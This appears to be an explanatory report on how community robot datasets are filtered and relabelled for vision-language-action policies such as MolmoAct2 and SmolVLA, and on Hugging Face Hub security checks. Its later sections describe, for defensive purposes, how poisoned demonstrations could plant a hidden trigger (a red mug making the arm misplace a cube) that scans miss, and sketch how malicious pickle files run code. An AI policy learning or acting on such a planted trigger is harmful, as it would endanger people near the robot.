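SmolVLA's builders sorted cameras and judged videos by hand. Eleven months later, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute in Seattle, pooled two and a half times as many datasets and used software for most of the selection. *MolmoAct2 Action Reasoning Models for Real-World Deployment* (Fang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting MolmoAct2-SO100/101 Dataset, which contains recordings by 377 users.

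| Robot type | Datasets | Episodes | Hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SO-100 | 921 | 31,101 | 141.7 |
| SO-101 | 299 | 6,898 | 41.6 |
| MOSS (a similar low-cost arm) | 2 | 60 | 0.2 |
| Total | 1,222 | 38,059 | 183.6 |

The average dataset has 31 episodes. Every action in the collection has six numbers, so it excludes the two-armed recordings that SmolVLA's list may include.

Community data made up about 27% of MolmoAct2's pretraining mix. Robot recordings were 90% of the mix, and the community collection supplied 30% of those recordings. Fang and colleagues also trained the policy's VLM, whereas SmolVLA's VLM was kept frozen, so community data could change how MolmoAct2 processes images and words as well as how it moves an arm.

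Fang and colleagues shuffled the order of the camera images from episode to episode so that the policy could not rely on a fixed order. This saved a lot of work because nobody had to open every dataset and sort its cameras into standard views.

### Structure, test runs and licences

The first of the filter's four stages checked each dataset's structure, including whether it had the required fields, valid arrays of actions and states, and any corrupt or missing values. Hugging Face removed datasets from Community Dataset v3 for similar faults.

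Next, the builders removed "eval-style" datasets. They do not define the term, but they probably searched for names starting with "eval", which the LeRobot tutorial uses for test runs of a trained policy. Leaving these recordings out makes sense because a half-trained policy often fails.

Searching dataset names for "eval" works only if contributors follow the naming convention, and LeRobot now offers more ways to record a policy's runs. Hugging Face's *LeRobot v0.6.0* (2026), released two months after MolmoAct2, added a mode in which a person watches the policy and takes over when it goes wrong. The example dataset for this mode is named "dagger_corrections", which this search would miss. LeRobot marks the frames the person controlled, so a future filter could use those marks instead.

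The third stage checked each dataset's licence and "codebase", neither of which concerns what the robot does. The licence matters because Ai2 both trained on the data and published it. "Codebase" probably refers to the LeRobot format version, which affects whether the training code can read the files.

Fang and colleagues report that they collected 1,660 dataset entries and that the last of four filtering stages, a quality score called TOPReward, removed 438 of them. That leaves 1,222, so the 1,660 must be the number left after the first three stages, unless those stages removed nothing. The researchers do not say how many datasets they started with.

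TOPReward thus rejected 26% of the datasets that reached it. Hugging Face's mostly technical checks removed 7% of v3.

### How TOPReward scores a video

In *TOPReward*, Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026) describe a way to estimate a robot's progress without training a new model. Several of them, including Chen, also worked on MolmoAct2.

The method gives an ordinary VLM a video and a statement that the robot in it completes a certain task. It then asks whether the statement is true. The VLM does not write an answer. Instead, the software reads off the probability that the next word would be "True" and takes the logarithm:

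$$r_t = \log p(\text{True} \mid I_{1:t}, \ell)$$

Here *I*<sub>1:t</sub> is the video frames up to time *t*, and ℓ is the task text. The score is never above zero, and it rises with the probability that the VLM assigns to success. A probability of 50% gives −0.7, and 1% gives −4.6.

The software traces progress by scoring longer and longer clips of the same episode. In an invented example of a robot putting a cube in a box, the score might be −5 as the gripper approaches, −3 once it holds the cube and −0.8 when the cube is in the box. Chen and colleagues then rescale each episode's scores to run from 0 to 1, which makes the curves easier to compare. A filter has to use the raw scores, because rescaling gives even a failed episode a top score of 1.

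An earlier method, GVL, prompted the VLM to write a progress percentage for each frame. Chen and colleagues suspected that open VLMs understand robot videos fairly well but are bad at expressing progress as a number. Their results support this, since the same VLM did far better when they read its probabilities instead of its written percentages.

They tested TOPReward on a benchmark of their own recordings. These are the main results with Qwen3-VL-8B, an open VLM with about 8 billion parameters:

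| Question | Episodes | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the score rise as the robot progresses? | 497 successes on four robot platforms | Rank correlation of 0.94 (GVL: 0.32) |
| Does the score depend on the task text? | 150 successes on LeRobot arms | Mean of −1.68 with the right text, −5.04 with a wrong one |
| Can it tell success from failure? | 150 successes and 129 failures on LeRobot arms | ROC-AUC of 0.94 |

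The rank correlation is 1 if the score rises at every step, so a score that simply increased with the time elapsed in the clip would also get 1, whatever the robot was doing.

The test with wrong task texts is more convincing. The mean score was −1.68 with the right text and −5.04 with the wrong text, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 19% and 0.6%, so the text clearly affected the VLM's scores. But 19% is low for a successful robot with the right text, so the score is not a literal chance of success. Anyone who filters with it needs good examples to show what a high score looks like.

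An ROC-AUC of 0.94 means that a randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure 94% of the time. But Chen and colleagues used a more elaborate score for this test. They measured how much the VLM's preference for "True" over "False" grew during the video, and combined this with a separate yes-or-no question about the whole video. Fang and colleagues mention only the "mean TOPReward", so they may have used the plain score, and the 94% may not apply to their filter.

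MolmoAct2 also does not name the VLM that did the scoring. With Molmo2-8B, another open VLM, the rank correlation fell to 0.62. Chen and colleagues also found that a small change to the prompt, wrapping it in the format that chatbots use, lowered Qwen's average correlation across three robot platforms from 0.95 to 0.50.

Hobbyists' videos may be harder to score than the benchmark videos because they have odd camera angles, poor lighting, and task descriptions that are often useless. Nobody has published TOPReward's error rate on hobbyists' videos.

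### What the score leaves out

TOPReward uses only video frames and the task text. By default, the LeRobot version uses one camera and at most 16 frames, according to Hugging Face's *TOPReward* documentation. In a 15-second episode, the VLM would receive about one frame in 28 and could miss a brief slip.

The score also ignores the recorded actions, which the policy learns to copy. If a fault in the recording software delayed every recorded action by half a second relative to the video, the video would still look perfect and show the cube ending up in the box, so the score would not change.

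MolmoAct2's filter improves on SmolVLA's simpler one by checking whether the task succeeds. For example, a dataset of staged coffee spills labeled "Pour the coffee" should get a low TOPReward score if the spills are visible.

There is also some evidence that the TOPReward score helps in training. Chen and colleagues recorded 50 demonstrations for each of six tasks on an SO-100 arm and fine-tuned two versions of a policy on them, one with all frames weighted equally and one with more weight on moments when the score was rising. The second version did better on all six tasks and averaged 68%, compared with 48% for the first, with partial credit for unfinished tasks. With only ten trials per task, the size of the gain is uncertain. The experiment weighted moments within an episode, whereas Ai2 used the score to accept or reject whole datasets.

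### A threshold from audited datasets

Fang and colleagues set the passing threshold at the average TOPReward score of datasets that people had checked and judged to be of high quality. A community dataset passed if three episodes sampled from it had a mean score above this threshold.

This is a sensible way to calibrate a score that has no natural pass mark, but the MolmoAct2 paper does not report the threshold, the number of audited datasets or the standard that the human reviewers applied.

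The 74% pass rate for community datasets is also surprisingly high. The threshold is the audited datasets' average score, so if their scores were spread evenly around it, about half of even these good datasets would fail. One possible reason for the high pass rate is that a few very low scores can pull down an average of logarithms. For example, if four audited datasets scored −0.5, −0.7, −0.8 and −4.0, the threshold would be −1.5, and three of the four would pass. Community tasks may also be easier for a VLM to judge, because many of them involve moving one object into a container.

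Three episodes from each of 1,222 datasets make 3,666, so about 90% of the episodes in the final collection probably had no score that was used to decide whether to keep their dataset. Averaging also lets a dataset with a bad episode pass if its other scores are high enough. If the threshold were −2.5, a dataset with scores of −1, −1 and −5 would pass with a mean of −2.3.

### How many episodes would a reviewer need to check?

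The three-episode sample would be a weak check even if a careful person did the scoring. Take a dataset with 87 episodes, the average size in Community Dataset v1, and suppose that 3 of them are bad. The chance that a random sample of three misses all the bad ones is

$$\frac{84}{87} \times \frac{83}{86} \times \frac{82}{85} \approx 0.90$$

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the reviewer would need to check about 55 episodes, or nearly two thirds of the dataset. The same calculation for other numbers of bad episodes gives:

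| Bad episodes out of 87 | Chance that a check of 3 misses them all | Episodes to check for a 95% chance of finding one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 97% | 83 |
| 3 | 90% | 55 |
| 9 | 72% | 24 |
| 44 | 12% | 5 |

These figures assume that the sample is random and that the reviewer recognises bad episodes. Neither assumption is certain here, because Fang and colleagues don't explain how they chose the "last 3 sampled episodes", and TOPReward makes mistakes.

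So a sample of three can usually identify a dataset that is bad throughout, which may be all the builders wanted. It is much less useful for finding a few bad episodes in an otherwise good dataset.

Scoring every episode would have taken about ten times as much computation. That was probably feasible, because the builders ran a larger VLM on every episode to rewrite the task texts.

### New task texts for every episode

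Qwen3.5-27B, an open VLM from Alibaba, rewrote the texts. It has about nine times as many parameters as the VLM used for SmolVLA. It also received more input, with 12 frames spaced evenly through the episode from each camera that had not frozen. It wrote a separate instruction for each episode, whereas SmolVLA had one sentence per dataset.

In the prompt, which an appendix gives in full, Fang and colleagues tell the VLM to start with an action verb, cover everything the arm does, and pay attention to the colours and positions of objects. They also tell it not to assume that the arm is holding something, because arms also push objects, and to mention a grasp only if the wrist camera shows the gripper closed on the object.

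The prompt also sets a target length, which the software draws at random for each episode. Targets range from 5 to 25 words, and short ones are more common. Here is an invented example of what two different targets might produce:

```
Original text:     Test run
Target 6 words:    Put the lemon in the bowl
Target 19 words:   Pick up the yellow lemon from the left side of
                   the table and place it in the white bowl
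```

Varying the length should help a policy handle both short and detailed commands. It also avoids SmolVLA's 30-character limit, although very short targets may still exclude useful details, and long ones may lead the VLM to add details that aren't clearly visible.

Like SmolVLA's prompt, this one presents the contributor's text as the task and gives the VLM no way to report a mismatch. Its instruction to study "how the robot arm achieves the goal" also assumes that the arm succeeds. If the arm drops the lemon beside the bowl, the easiest answer is still "Put the lemon in the bowl".

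Across all of MolmoAct2's robot data, the number of unique task texts rose from 71,121 (22% of episodes) to 146,485 (46%). Ai2's release announcement, *MolmoAct 2* (2026), also reports this increase for the whole mixture. Unique texts in the community data rose from 707 to 16,205, about a fifth of the total increase.

The greater variety doesn't show that the new texts are more accurate. Some of the increase was bound to happen, because two identical episodes can get different texts if the software samples different target lengths for them. MolmoAct2 reports no error rate for the new texts and doesn't compare policies trained with the old and new ones.

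The builders may have rewritten the texts before they applied the TOPReward filter. Fang and colleagues give the 707 original texts as 1.5% of the community episodes and the 16,205 new ones as 34%. Both percentages imply about 47,000 episodes, roughly 9,000 more than the final collection has. (A separate summary of the final 38,059 episodes lists 12,818 unique texts.) The extra episodes could have come from the 438 rejected datasets, at about 20 each, if those datasets were still included when the texts were rewritten.

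The order matters because TOPReward's score depends on the text. If the filter used the original texts, a dataset of perfect demonstrations could fail because it was labeled "Test run". If it used the new texts, one VLM was checking whether a video matched another VLM's description of it. A dataset in which the arm knocks over cups could then pass with the accurate label "Knock over the cup".

Outsiders can investigate this because Ai2 released the training data in late May 2026. LeRobot has included TOPReward since July, and Hugging Face suggests using it to inspect dataset quality. Someone could score all 38,059 episodes with both the old and new texts and watch the lowest-scoring ones.

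### A method that also checks the actions

*RoboDrop* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, September 2026) describes a method for detecting bad demonstrations by their effect on training. The researchers start with a small set of demonstrations that they know to be good, then briefly train a policy on the unchecked data. For each frame, they calculate the gradient, which shows how that frame would change the policy's parameters, and compare it with the gradients from good frames that have a similar task text and a similar image. An episode gets a low score if its frames tend to change the parameters in a different direction from the good frames.

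Because the gradient depends on the recorded action, this method can detect faults that are invisible in the video. Xu and colleagues corrupted 10% of the episodes in a set of simulated tasks. RoboDrop ranked a good episode above a corrupted one 98.7% of the time when they altered the actions, and 96.1% of the time when they shifted the timing between video and actions. Sorting episodes by length, a common rule of thumb, did little better than chance at 53.3%.

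RoboDrop also helped with mistakes that occurred naturally. Xu and colleagues collected 100 real-robot episodes for each of four tasks, 80 from skilled operators and 20 from less skilled ones. A policy fine-tuned without the episodes RoboDrop flagged succeeded in 54 of 80 trials (67.5%), compared with 28 of 80 (35.0%) for one fine-tuned on all the episodes.

The main obstacle to using RoboDrop on community data is its need for a clean reference set, which Xu and colleagues acknowledge experts may have to collect or verify. They needed good examples of only four real-world tasks, each recorded under conditions they controlled. Ai2's collection comes from 377 users with different rooms, objects and camera positions, so a comparable reference set would need verified episodes from a large share of those setups.

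## How much community data improved robot performance

In June 2025, Shukor and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether community data improves robot performance. They compared SmolVLA with and without pretraining on community datasets, using a real SO-100 arm on three tasks: putting a cube in a box, stacking one cube on another, and sorting a red and a blue cube into separate boxes.

| Version of SmolVLA | Pick-and-place | Stacking | Sorting | Average |
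| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No community data, one policy per task | 55% | 45% | 20% | 40.0% |
| No community data, one policy for all three tasks | 80% | 40% | 35% | 51.7% |
| Community pretraining, one policy for all three tasks | 75% | 90% | 70% | 78.3% |

In the first two versions, the VLM still had its earlier training on images and text, but the action expert started from scratch.

The fair comparison is between the last two rows. Community pretraining raised the average by about 27 points, and all of the gain came from stacking and sorting. Performance on pick-and-place fell slightly, perhaps because the policy could already learn most of that task from the fine-tuning demonstrations.

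### What the scores mean

These figures are average scores with partial credit, although Shukor and colleagues call them success rates. In pick-and-place and stacking, grasping the cube earns half a point and placing it correctly earns the other half. In sorting, each of the two grasps and two correct placements earns a quarter point.

The improvement in stacking is large even allowing for partial credit. An incomplete attempt earns at most half a point, so a policy that averages 90% must complete at least 80% of its attempts, while one that averages 40% can complete at most 40%. The share of completed stacks therefore at least doubled.

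Sorting scores are harder to interpret. A policy that always failed at the last step would score 75%, so a policy that scored 70% could have sorted both cubes in seven of ten attempts or in none.

For fine-tuning, the builders recorded 50 demonstrations per task, ten from each of five starting positions, so a policy for all three tasks learned from 150 demonstrations. The pretrained version also had 200,000 extra training steps, but the builders found that much shorter fine-tuning worked nearly as well. The extra steps alone therefore probably don't explain the pretrained version's advantage.

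The builders don't state how many attempts lie behind each score. They used ten in a separate timing test, and every score in the table is a multiple of 5%, which fits ten attempts. For an average score *p* over *n* attempts, the standard error is at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With ten attempts per task, this gives the following rough ranges for the effect of pretraining:

| Task | Change in score | Approximate 95% range |
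| --- | --- | --- |
| Pick-and-place | −5 points | −42 to +32 |
| Stacking | +50 points | +14 to +86 |
| Sorting | +35 points | −6 to +76 |
| Average | +27 points | +5 to +48 |

Community pretraining probably helped, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The ranges also don't include random variation between training runs, because the builders report no repeated runs.

Sorting scores also depended on how the robot ran the policy. The pretrained policy scored 70% when it finished each chunk of movements before planning the next, but 50% when it planned the next chunk while moving.

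### Better than no robot data

The experiment compares community data with no robot data. It doesn't show that recordings from many homes are better than the same number of hours from one careful lab, as they should be if the argument for variety is right.

The test tasks were also similar to tasks in the training data. SmolVLA's dataset list includes datasets named "so100_stack_cube", "stack_two_red_cubes" and "so100_pick_cube_in_box". The benefit could be smaller for tasks that hobbyists rarely record.

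Shukor and colleagues also fine-tuned π0, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, on the same three tasks. It has about seven times as many parameters as SmolVLA, and its developers pretrained it on 10,000 hours of data from various robots. It averaged 61.7%, better than SmolVLA without community data but 17 points worse than SmolVLA with it. Perhaps about 98 hours of data from the arm used in the tests helped more than 10,000 hours from other robots. But the two models also differ in design, and with ten attempts per task, the 17-point gap could be chance.

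The pretrained SmolVLA, tested on putting a Lego brick in a transparent box with an SO-101 arm, scored 90% from familiar starting positions and 50% from new ones, compared with 70% and 40% for ACT, the small single-task policy. Its developers say they used no SO-101 data in pretraining, so the result may indicate that the benefit of pretraining carries over to a closely related arm. However, they did not test a version of SmolVLA without pretraining on this task.

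SmolVLA averaged 87.3% on LIBERO and 57.3% on Meta-World, two sets of simulated tasks. The versions tested had no robot pretraining, so these results provide no evidence about community data.

### MolmoAct2 without fine-tuning

In May 2026, Fang and colleagues set a harder test on an SO-100. They gave the policies no demonstrations of the test tasks and used objects that were new to them. The arm had a wrist camera and an external camera in a random position. (An appendix calls the position fixed, so perhaps they chose a random spot once and left the camera there.)

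Each policy had 15 attempts per task. Reaching the object earned 0.25 points, picking it up 0.5 and placing it correctly 1.

| Task | SmolVLA | π0, trained on community data | MolmoAct2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fork on plate | 3.3% | 30.0% | 70.0% |
| Stack blocks | 5.0% | 6.7% | 20.0% |
| Tissues in basket | 0.0% | 20.0% | 73.3% |
| Pen on notebook | 3.3% | 80.0% | 86.7% |
| Block in box | 0.0% | 90.0% | 33.3% |
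| Average | 2.3% | 45.3% | 56.7% |

Community uploads made up 30% of the robot data in pretraining and supplied all of MolmoAct2's SO-100 and SO-101 recordings. Fang and colleagues then trained the tested version for another 100,000 updates on those recordings alone. They note that MolmoAct2 works without fine-tuning only on robot types for which they had a lot of training data, so community data very likely made the 56.7% result possible.

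How much the community data contributed to MolmoAct2's score is unclear. The model also trained on other robots' data and millions of image and text examples, and Fang and colleagues did not test a version without the community data.

MolmoAct2's 11-point lead over π0 is little evidence of the value of community data, because π0 had been fine-tuned on the same collection. The lead could also be due to chance, since the same rough calculation gives a range of −1 to 24 points. π0 did far better than MolmoAct2 at putting a block in a box, a typical hobbyist task.

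SmolVLA's 2.3% is the closest to a negative result. Its scores are too low for it to have completed a task in any of its 75 attempts. Pretraining on community data seems to have given SmolVLA a useful start for fine-tuning, but not the ability to work on an unfamiliar desk.

The test was difficult for SmolVLA, which its developers had evaluated on real robots only after fine-tuning. The other two policies also learned from community recordings, so training on such recordings can't by itself explain SmolVLA's failure. The other two were larger models and had more training, and Ai2's collection was bigger and more carefully filtered. Any of these differences could have affected the results.

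Fang and colleagues also used a similar recipe to train a version of MolmoAct2 for the Franka, a more expensive research arm, on data from DROID, a large collection that many people recorded with one standard setup. DROID supplied 17.8 million frames, slightly fewer than the 19.8 million in the community collection, yet this version averaged 87.1% on five tasks with unfamiliar objects. The arm and the tasks were different, so the gap may have little to do with data quality, though it is consistent with community recordings being less useful per frame.

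### PDRVLA and the current state of open policies

In *PDRVLA*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) describe a policy from October 2026 that they trained entirely on public data, including selected parts of Community Dataset v1, v2 and v3. They don't say how much of these datasets they selected.

Even if Wang and colleagues had used all three community collections in full, these would make up only about 2% of PDRVLA's real-robot hours. The collections together hold about 68,000 episodes and 345 hours, while PDRVLA's real-robot data totals 1.26 million episodes and 14,893 hours.

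The PDRVLA paper tests its policy in simulation, on other types of robot, after fine-tuning it for each benchmark, and doesn't include a version trained without the community data. The scores are therefore almost no evidence of the uploads' value, but they show how far policies have advanced since SmolVLA.

| Policy | Date | Average on LIBERO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SmolVLA | June 2025 | 87.3% |
| MolmoAct2 | May 2026 | 97.2% |
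| PDRVLA | October 2026 | 99.3% |

LIBERO is now too easy to reveal differences between the best policies. On LIBERO-Plus, which varies conditions such as lighting and camera angle, PDRVLA scored 89.9% overall and 75.2% when the robot started in a different pose. On eight kitchen tasks from another simulator, including loading a dishwasher, PDRVLA's best average was 32%.

Tasks on real robots also remain difficult. MolmoAct2 averaged about 50% on eight two-armed tasks, even after fine-tuning on each one. Neither of the later papers repeats SmolVLA's three cube tasks, so its 78.3% is best read as a June 2025 result. No outside group seems to have published a replication of the comparison between training with and without community data.

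### The missing comparisons

None of the three papers reports how a policy performs without the filtering, the new task texts or the camera handling.

Shukor and colleagues call inconsistent camera naming "detrimental" but don't give a figure for its effect. Fang and colleagues' MolmoAct2 worked with a shuffled camera order, so sorting the cameras manually may be unnecessary, at least for a larger model whose VLM also learns from the robot data. However, Fang and colleagues did not test a fixed order on the community data.

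The many ablations all used LIBERO. They varied the VLM, the way it passes information to the action expert, and the fine-tuning method. Replacing the general VLM with one trained further on spatial reasoning raised the score on long tasks from 77.6% to 83.6%. None of the ablations removed the community data, the TOPReward filter or the new task texts.

In the closest PDRVLA experiment to a test of relabelling, Wang and colleagues added text describing the scene, the robot's progress and its next movement. A VLM wrote the first two descriptions, and software derived the third from recorded gripper positions. They then trained a policy to produce these descriptions. Without generating them at test time, the policy improved from 97.1% to 98.2% on LIBERO but fell from 79.6% to 79.3% on LIBERO-Plus. The result may not apply to community uploads, because the descriptions added detail to other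 robot datasets rather than replacing bad labels.

The best evidence for filtering is still the RoboDrop experiment, in which removing suspect episodes nearly doubled a policy's success rate. Filtering could help more with messy community data, or less if it also removes useful variety.

Someone could test the effect of relabelling with fairly little compute by repeating MolmoAct2's final SO-100/101 training stage with the contributors' original task texts, then running the same five robot tasks. That stage took about 1,152 GPU hours, a fifth of the time for pretraining. The earlier stages would still have used the new texts, so the experiment would probably underestimate the effect of relabelling.

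## What checks an upload receives on the Hugging Face Hub

The Hub accepts an uploaded dataset's files before it starts scanning them. Hugging Face documents several scans, which look for malicious code and leaked passwords.

### The automatic scans

The most basic scan uses ClamAV, a free antivirus program. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, ClamAV checks every file in a repository (the folder that holds a dataset or model on the Hub) at each commit (a saved set of changes). Hugging Face's *2024 Security Feature Highlights* explains that it looks for the signatures of known malware. In August 2025, Cisco, which develops ClamAV, announced that an updated version would scan every public file on the Hub, including files that aren't models.

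If ClamAV flags a file, the Hub shows visitors a warning, and Hugging Face advises the owner to remove the file. The company doesn't mention blocking the upload or later downloads. A model builder who downloads hundreds of datasets with a script might never open the page with the warning. Scanning can take a few minutes, and a file without a badge may still be waiting to be scanned or may have caused an error.

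A program called TruffleHog searches each upload for passwords and access keys, which mainly protects the contributor. According to Hugging Face's *Secrets Scanning*, the uploader gets an email if TruffleHog confirms that a key works, although users can turn these emails off.

Ayrey's *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets* reports 221,303 working keys still online in 6,003 public datasets, or about 0.4% of the 1.5 million that Hugging Face says it hosts. Truffle Security's *TruffleHog partners with Hugging Face to scan for secrets* reports that TruffleHog scans only new or modified files, so some of the keys may predate the check. But their number also suggests that many owners miss or ignore the emails.

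The Hub also displays results from two other companies' scanners, which look for malicious code. According to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*, JFrog's scanner checks model files. Protect AI's Guardian scans the files in public repositories, which Hugging Face doesn't limit to models.

In October 2025, Hugging Face added results from VirusTotal, a large database of malware reports. *Hugging Face and VirusTotal collaborate to strengthen AI security* (xcid and bquintero, 2025) explains that the file stays on the Hub, which sends VirusTotal only its hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents. If VirusTotal has analysed an identical file before, the Hub shows the result.

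Looking up a file's hash on VirusTotal works well for malware that people copy, but a newly recorded video has a new hash, so VirusTotal will normally have no result for it. VirusTotal (2025) mentions data poisoning and hidden backdoors as growing threats, but the tools it describes analyse code and file formats.

| Check | What it looks for | Covers datasets? | What happens next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
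| ClamAV | Known malware in any file | Yes | Warning on the repository |
| Pickle scan | Suspicious functions in pickle files | Yes, if they contain pickle files | Highlight beside the file |
| TruffleHog | Working passwords and keys | Yes | Email to the uploader |
| JFrog | Malicious code in models | Described only for models | Result on the Hub |
| Guardian | Exploits in pickle and other formats | Apparently | Result on the Hub |
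| VirusTotal | Files it has already analysed | Yes | Result on the Hub |

### Why pickle files are dangerous

Pickle is a Python format for saving data, and many older AI models use it. A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python follows to rebuild the saved data. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that these instructions can import a function and call it, so opening a pickle file can run code chosen by whoever made it. Here is a simplified illustration:

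```
Harmless file:    store 12.5; store 48.0; make a list; stop
Malicious file:   import "exec"; store "<code that steals passwords>";
                  call exec on the stored text; stop
```

The Hub's pickle scanner reads the instructions in a pickle file without executing them. It lists the functions the file would import and highlights any that look suspicious. Hugging Face warns that the scan is "not 100% foolproof" and leaves the final decision to the user.

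In January 2025, the security company ReversingLabs reported two malicious models that had evaded the scanner, as described in CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable ‘pickles’*. The models probably escaped detection because they used an unusual compression format. ReversingLabs also found that the scanner could miss malicious code in broken pickle files because it checked whether a file was valid before looking for dangerous functions. Python follows the instructions in a pickle file one by one, so malicious code near the start could run before Python reached the broken part. Hugging Face quickly removed the models and improved the scanner.

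A standard LeRobot dataset contains no pickle files. Its Parquet tables store typed columns of values, and its MP4 files store compressed video. Neither format is designed to make the computer call a function, as a pickle file can, so the software reads the contents as data, such as joint positions.

The risk is lower but not zero, because a bug in the software that reads a file can still let an attacker run code. For example, until a fix in 2023, PyArrow, a widely used library for reading Parquet files, had a flaw that let a specially crafted file run code.

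The file format does not protect against poisoned content. In the earlier example, where the arm drops the cube outside the box whenever a red mug is present, the episodes consist of ordinary joint positions and video. The harm comes from what the policy learns from them, so an antivirus program would correctly classify the files as safe to open, and the training software would read them without error.

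### The LeRobot flaw of 2026

LeRobot had a serious security flaw involving pickle, but it was in the software for running policies. Robot owners can run a policy on a separate, more powerful computer called a policy server. Hugging Face's *Asynchronous Robot Inference* explains how the robot's computer sends its latest observations to the server and gets actions back.

LeRobot used pickle to open these messages without checking who had sent them, so anyone who could reach the server over the network could take control of it by sending a malicious message. A malicious server could take control of the robot's computer in the same way.

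NIST (2026), the US standards agency, lists the flaw as CVE-2026-25874 and says it affects LeRobot versions up to 0.5.1. MITRE's entry in the public register of software flaws, *LeRobot Unsafe Deserialization Remote Code Execution via gRPC* (2026), rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10.

The security researcher Valentin Lobstein published details of the problem in April 2026, but The Hacker News (2026) reported that someone else had told the LeRobot team about it in December 2025. The team acknowledged the problem in January and said that part of the code needed to be almost entirely rewritten. Steven Palma, LeRobot's technical lead, said security had not been a strong focus because people mainly used LeRobot for research and prototypes.

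The flaw was still unpatched in April, and the team planned to fix it in version 0.6.0. Hugging Face released that version on 7 July 2026, but the announcement doesn't mention the flaw or a fix. OSV's *CVE-2026-25874* (2026), an entry in another vulnerability database, was last modified on 16 July and still lists 0.5.1 as the last affected version.

These records don't confirm that version 0.6.0 contains the fix, although it may well do so. NIST's entry already gave 0.5.1 as the limit in April, before version 0.6.0 existed, and OSV generates its entry from the public register.

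An attacker could exploit the server without uploading a dataset, and fixing the server would not protect a policy from poisoned training data. A policy trained with a fully patched copy of LeRobot would still learn from the red mug episodes.

### What moderators can do

Hugging Face also has a content policy, which bans sexual material involving minors, illegal content and infringements of intellectual property, among other things. The policy dates from April 2025 and was still in force in October 2026, according to *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a page on ConductAtlas, an independent archive of companies' terms.

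The most relevant rule for robot data appears in ConductAtlas' *Platform Abuse and Security Violations*. It bans malicious code and "Content designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices". A robot is a device, so this rule could plausibly cover a dataset designed to make a robot misbehave. The rule doesn't mention poisoned or mislabelled data, though Hugging Face reserves the right to moderate other kinds of content as AI creates new risks.

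To apply the rule, moderators would have to judge the uploader's intentions. The user kantine's staged failures, for example, were legitimate research data, but an attacker could upload very similar recordings with misleading labels, and moderators might not be able to distinguish the two from the videos alone.

To report a repository, a user opens a menu on its page, chooses a reason and writes a description. The reasons listed in Hugging Face's *Moderation* are an ethical issue, a legal issue, "not working" and "other". Submitting the report opens a public discussion, so the uploader can see it.

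After reviewing a report, Hugging Face can ask the owner for changes, make the content less prominent, restrict interactions, remove the content or close the account. The policy text in ConductAtlas' *Account Suspension and Termination Authority* lists these options. ConductAtlas also notes that the policy sets no timetable for resolving complaints about these decisions.

Hugging Face staff act on some reports. In a discussion titled *Illegal or restricted content*, an employee, no-mad, told the owners of a hosted app that staff had flagged it after a private report. The owners could still edit the app, and no-mad offered to reinstate it once they fixed the problem.

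Hugging Face said in *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) that it preferred users to resolve disputes together, "intervening only when necessary". This approach relies partly on users noticing problems, but a dataset with 15 short episodes may have few viewers, and someone who watches one clip could easily miss a bad episode.

### Does any check compare the video with the label?

Hugging Face's security menu lists scans for malware, pickle files and secrets, the scanners from Protect AI and JFrog, and account protections. Its documentation of Hub security and moderation describes no check that a demonstration matches its label. A dataset labelled "Put the cube in the box" could pass every scan even if the arm failed at the task in all 50 episodes.

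Hugging Face offers software that could help find such a dataset. Besides TOPReward, LeRobot 0.6.0 includes Robometer, a model trained on more than a million robot recordings. It uses a video and an instruction to estimate the robot's progress and whether the robot succeeded. But users have to run these tools themselves, and the Hub's documentation doesn't list them among the checks on new uploads.

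Any comparison of videos with labels therefore falls to the model builders, who did some of it for SmolVLA and MolmoAct2.

### Who is behind an account?

Any registered user can publish a dataset. Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* requires a strong password, and users can add two-factor authentication. These measures make it harder to break into an account, but they don't show who opened it or whether that person owns a robot.

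One person could presumably open several accounts, so a builder who uses the number of contributors to judge variety may overestimate it. MolmoAct2's 377 users, for example, may not be 377 independent people. An attacker could also spread poisoned datasets across several accounts so that no single account looked unusually large.

Users can sign their commits with a GPG key, a cryptographic key that links a change to the key's owner. Hugging Face says a signature guarantees a file's origin but not its safety. If the student signs a dataset, a builder can tell that it came from someone with the student's key, but not whether the student recorded the episodes properly.

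The Hub's "verified" label on a commit can't mean that a person checked the contents. It appears, for example, on a file update by Hugging Face's HuggingFaceDocBuilder, which seems to be an automated account.

An attacker might also take over a trusted account. The Hacker News listed stolen access keys among the possible consequences of the LeRobot flaw, and Ayrey's results show that people also publish working keys by accident. Anyone who obtained a key with permission to edit a contributor's datasets could make changes in that contributor's name, and a builder who relied on the account's good record would have little warning.

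### Changes after selection

Owners can change their datasets even after a builder has selected them. Suppose a builder watches some clips from "cube-in-box" in April and adds its name to a list. In May, the owner replaces five episodes. If the builder's script downloads the latest version in June, the training set will include five episodes that nobody on the team has seen.

The Hub records such changes as commits, each with its own ID and a pointer to the commit before it. For large files, the Hub also records a SHA-256 hash, which changes if even one byte of the file changes. In the HuggingFaceDocBuilder example, the new file was 75 bytes larger than the old one and had a different hash.

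The record helps only if the builder uses it. By default, the Hub's download software fetches the latest version, but a builder can "pin" a dataset by giving a commit ID:

```python
from huggingface_hub import snapshot_download

# Latest version, which the owner can change
snapshot_download("student/cube-in-box", repo_type="dataset")

# One fixed version
snapshot_download("student/cube-in-box", repo_type="dataset",
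                  revision="<full commit ID>")
```

The owner can't put different files behind the same ID. They could delete the dataset, but then the download would fail and the builder would notice. Pinning is useful only if the builder inspects the version they pin.

Copying the files into a pooled collection, as Hugging Face did for Community Dataset v1, also protects against later changes by contributors. Builders who use the collection should still pin its version, because its owner can update it.

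Neither method helps if the dataset was already poisoned when the builder selected it. A fixed copy can also preserve mistakes. If the student finds and corrects wrong labels on ten episodes, the pooled collection will keep the old labels until someone updates it.

### Downloads from unknown accounts

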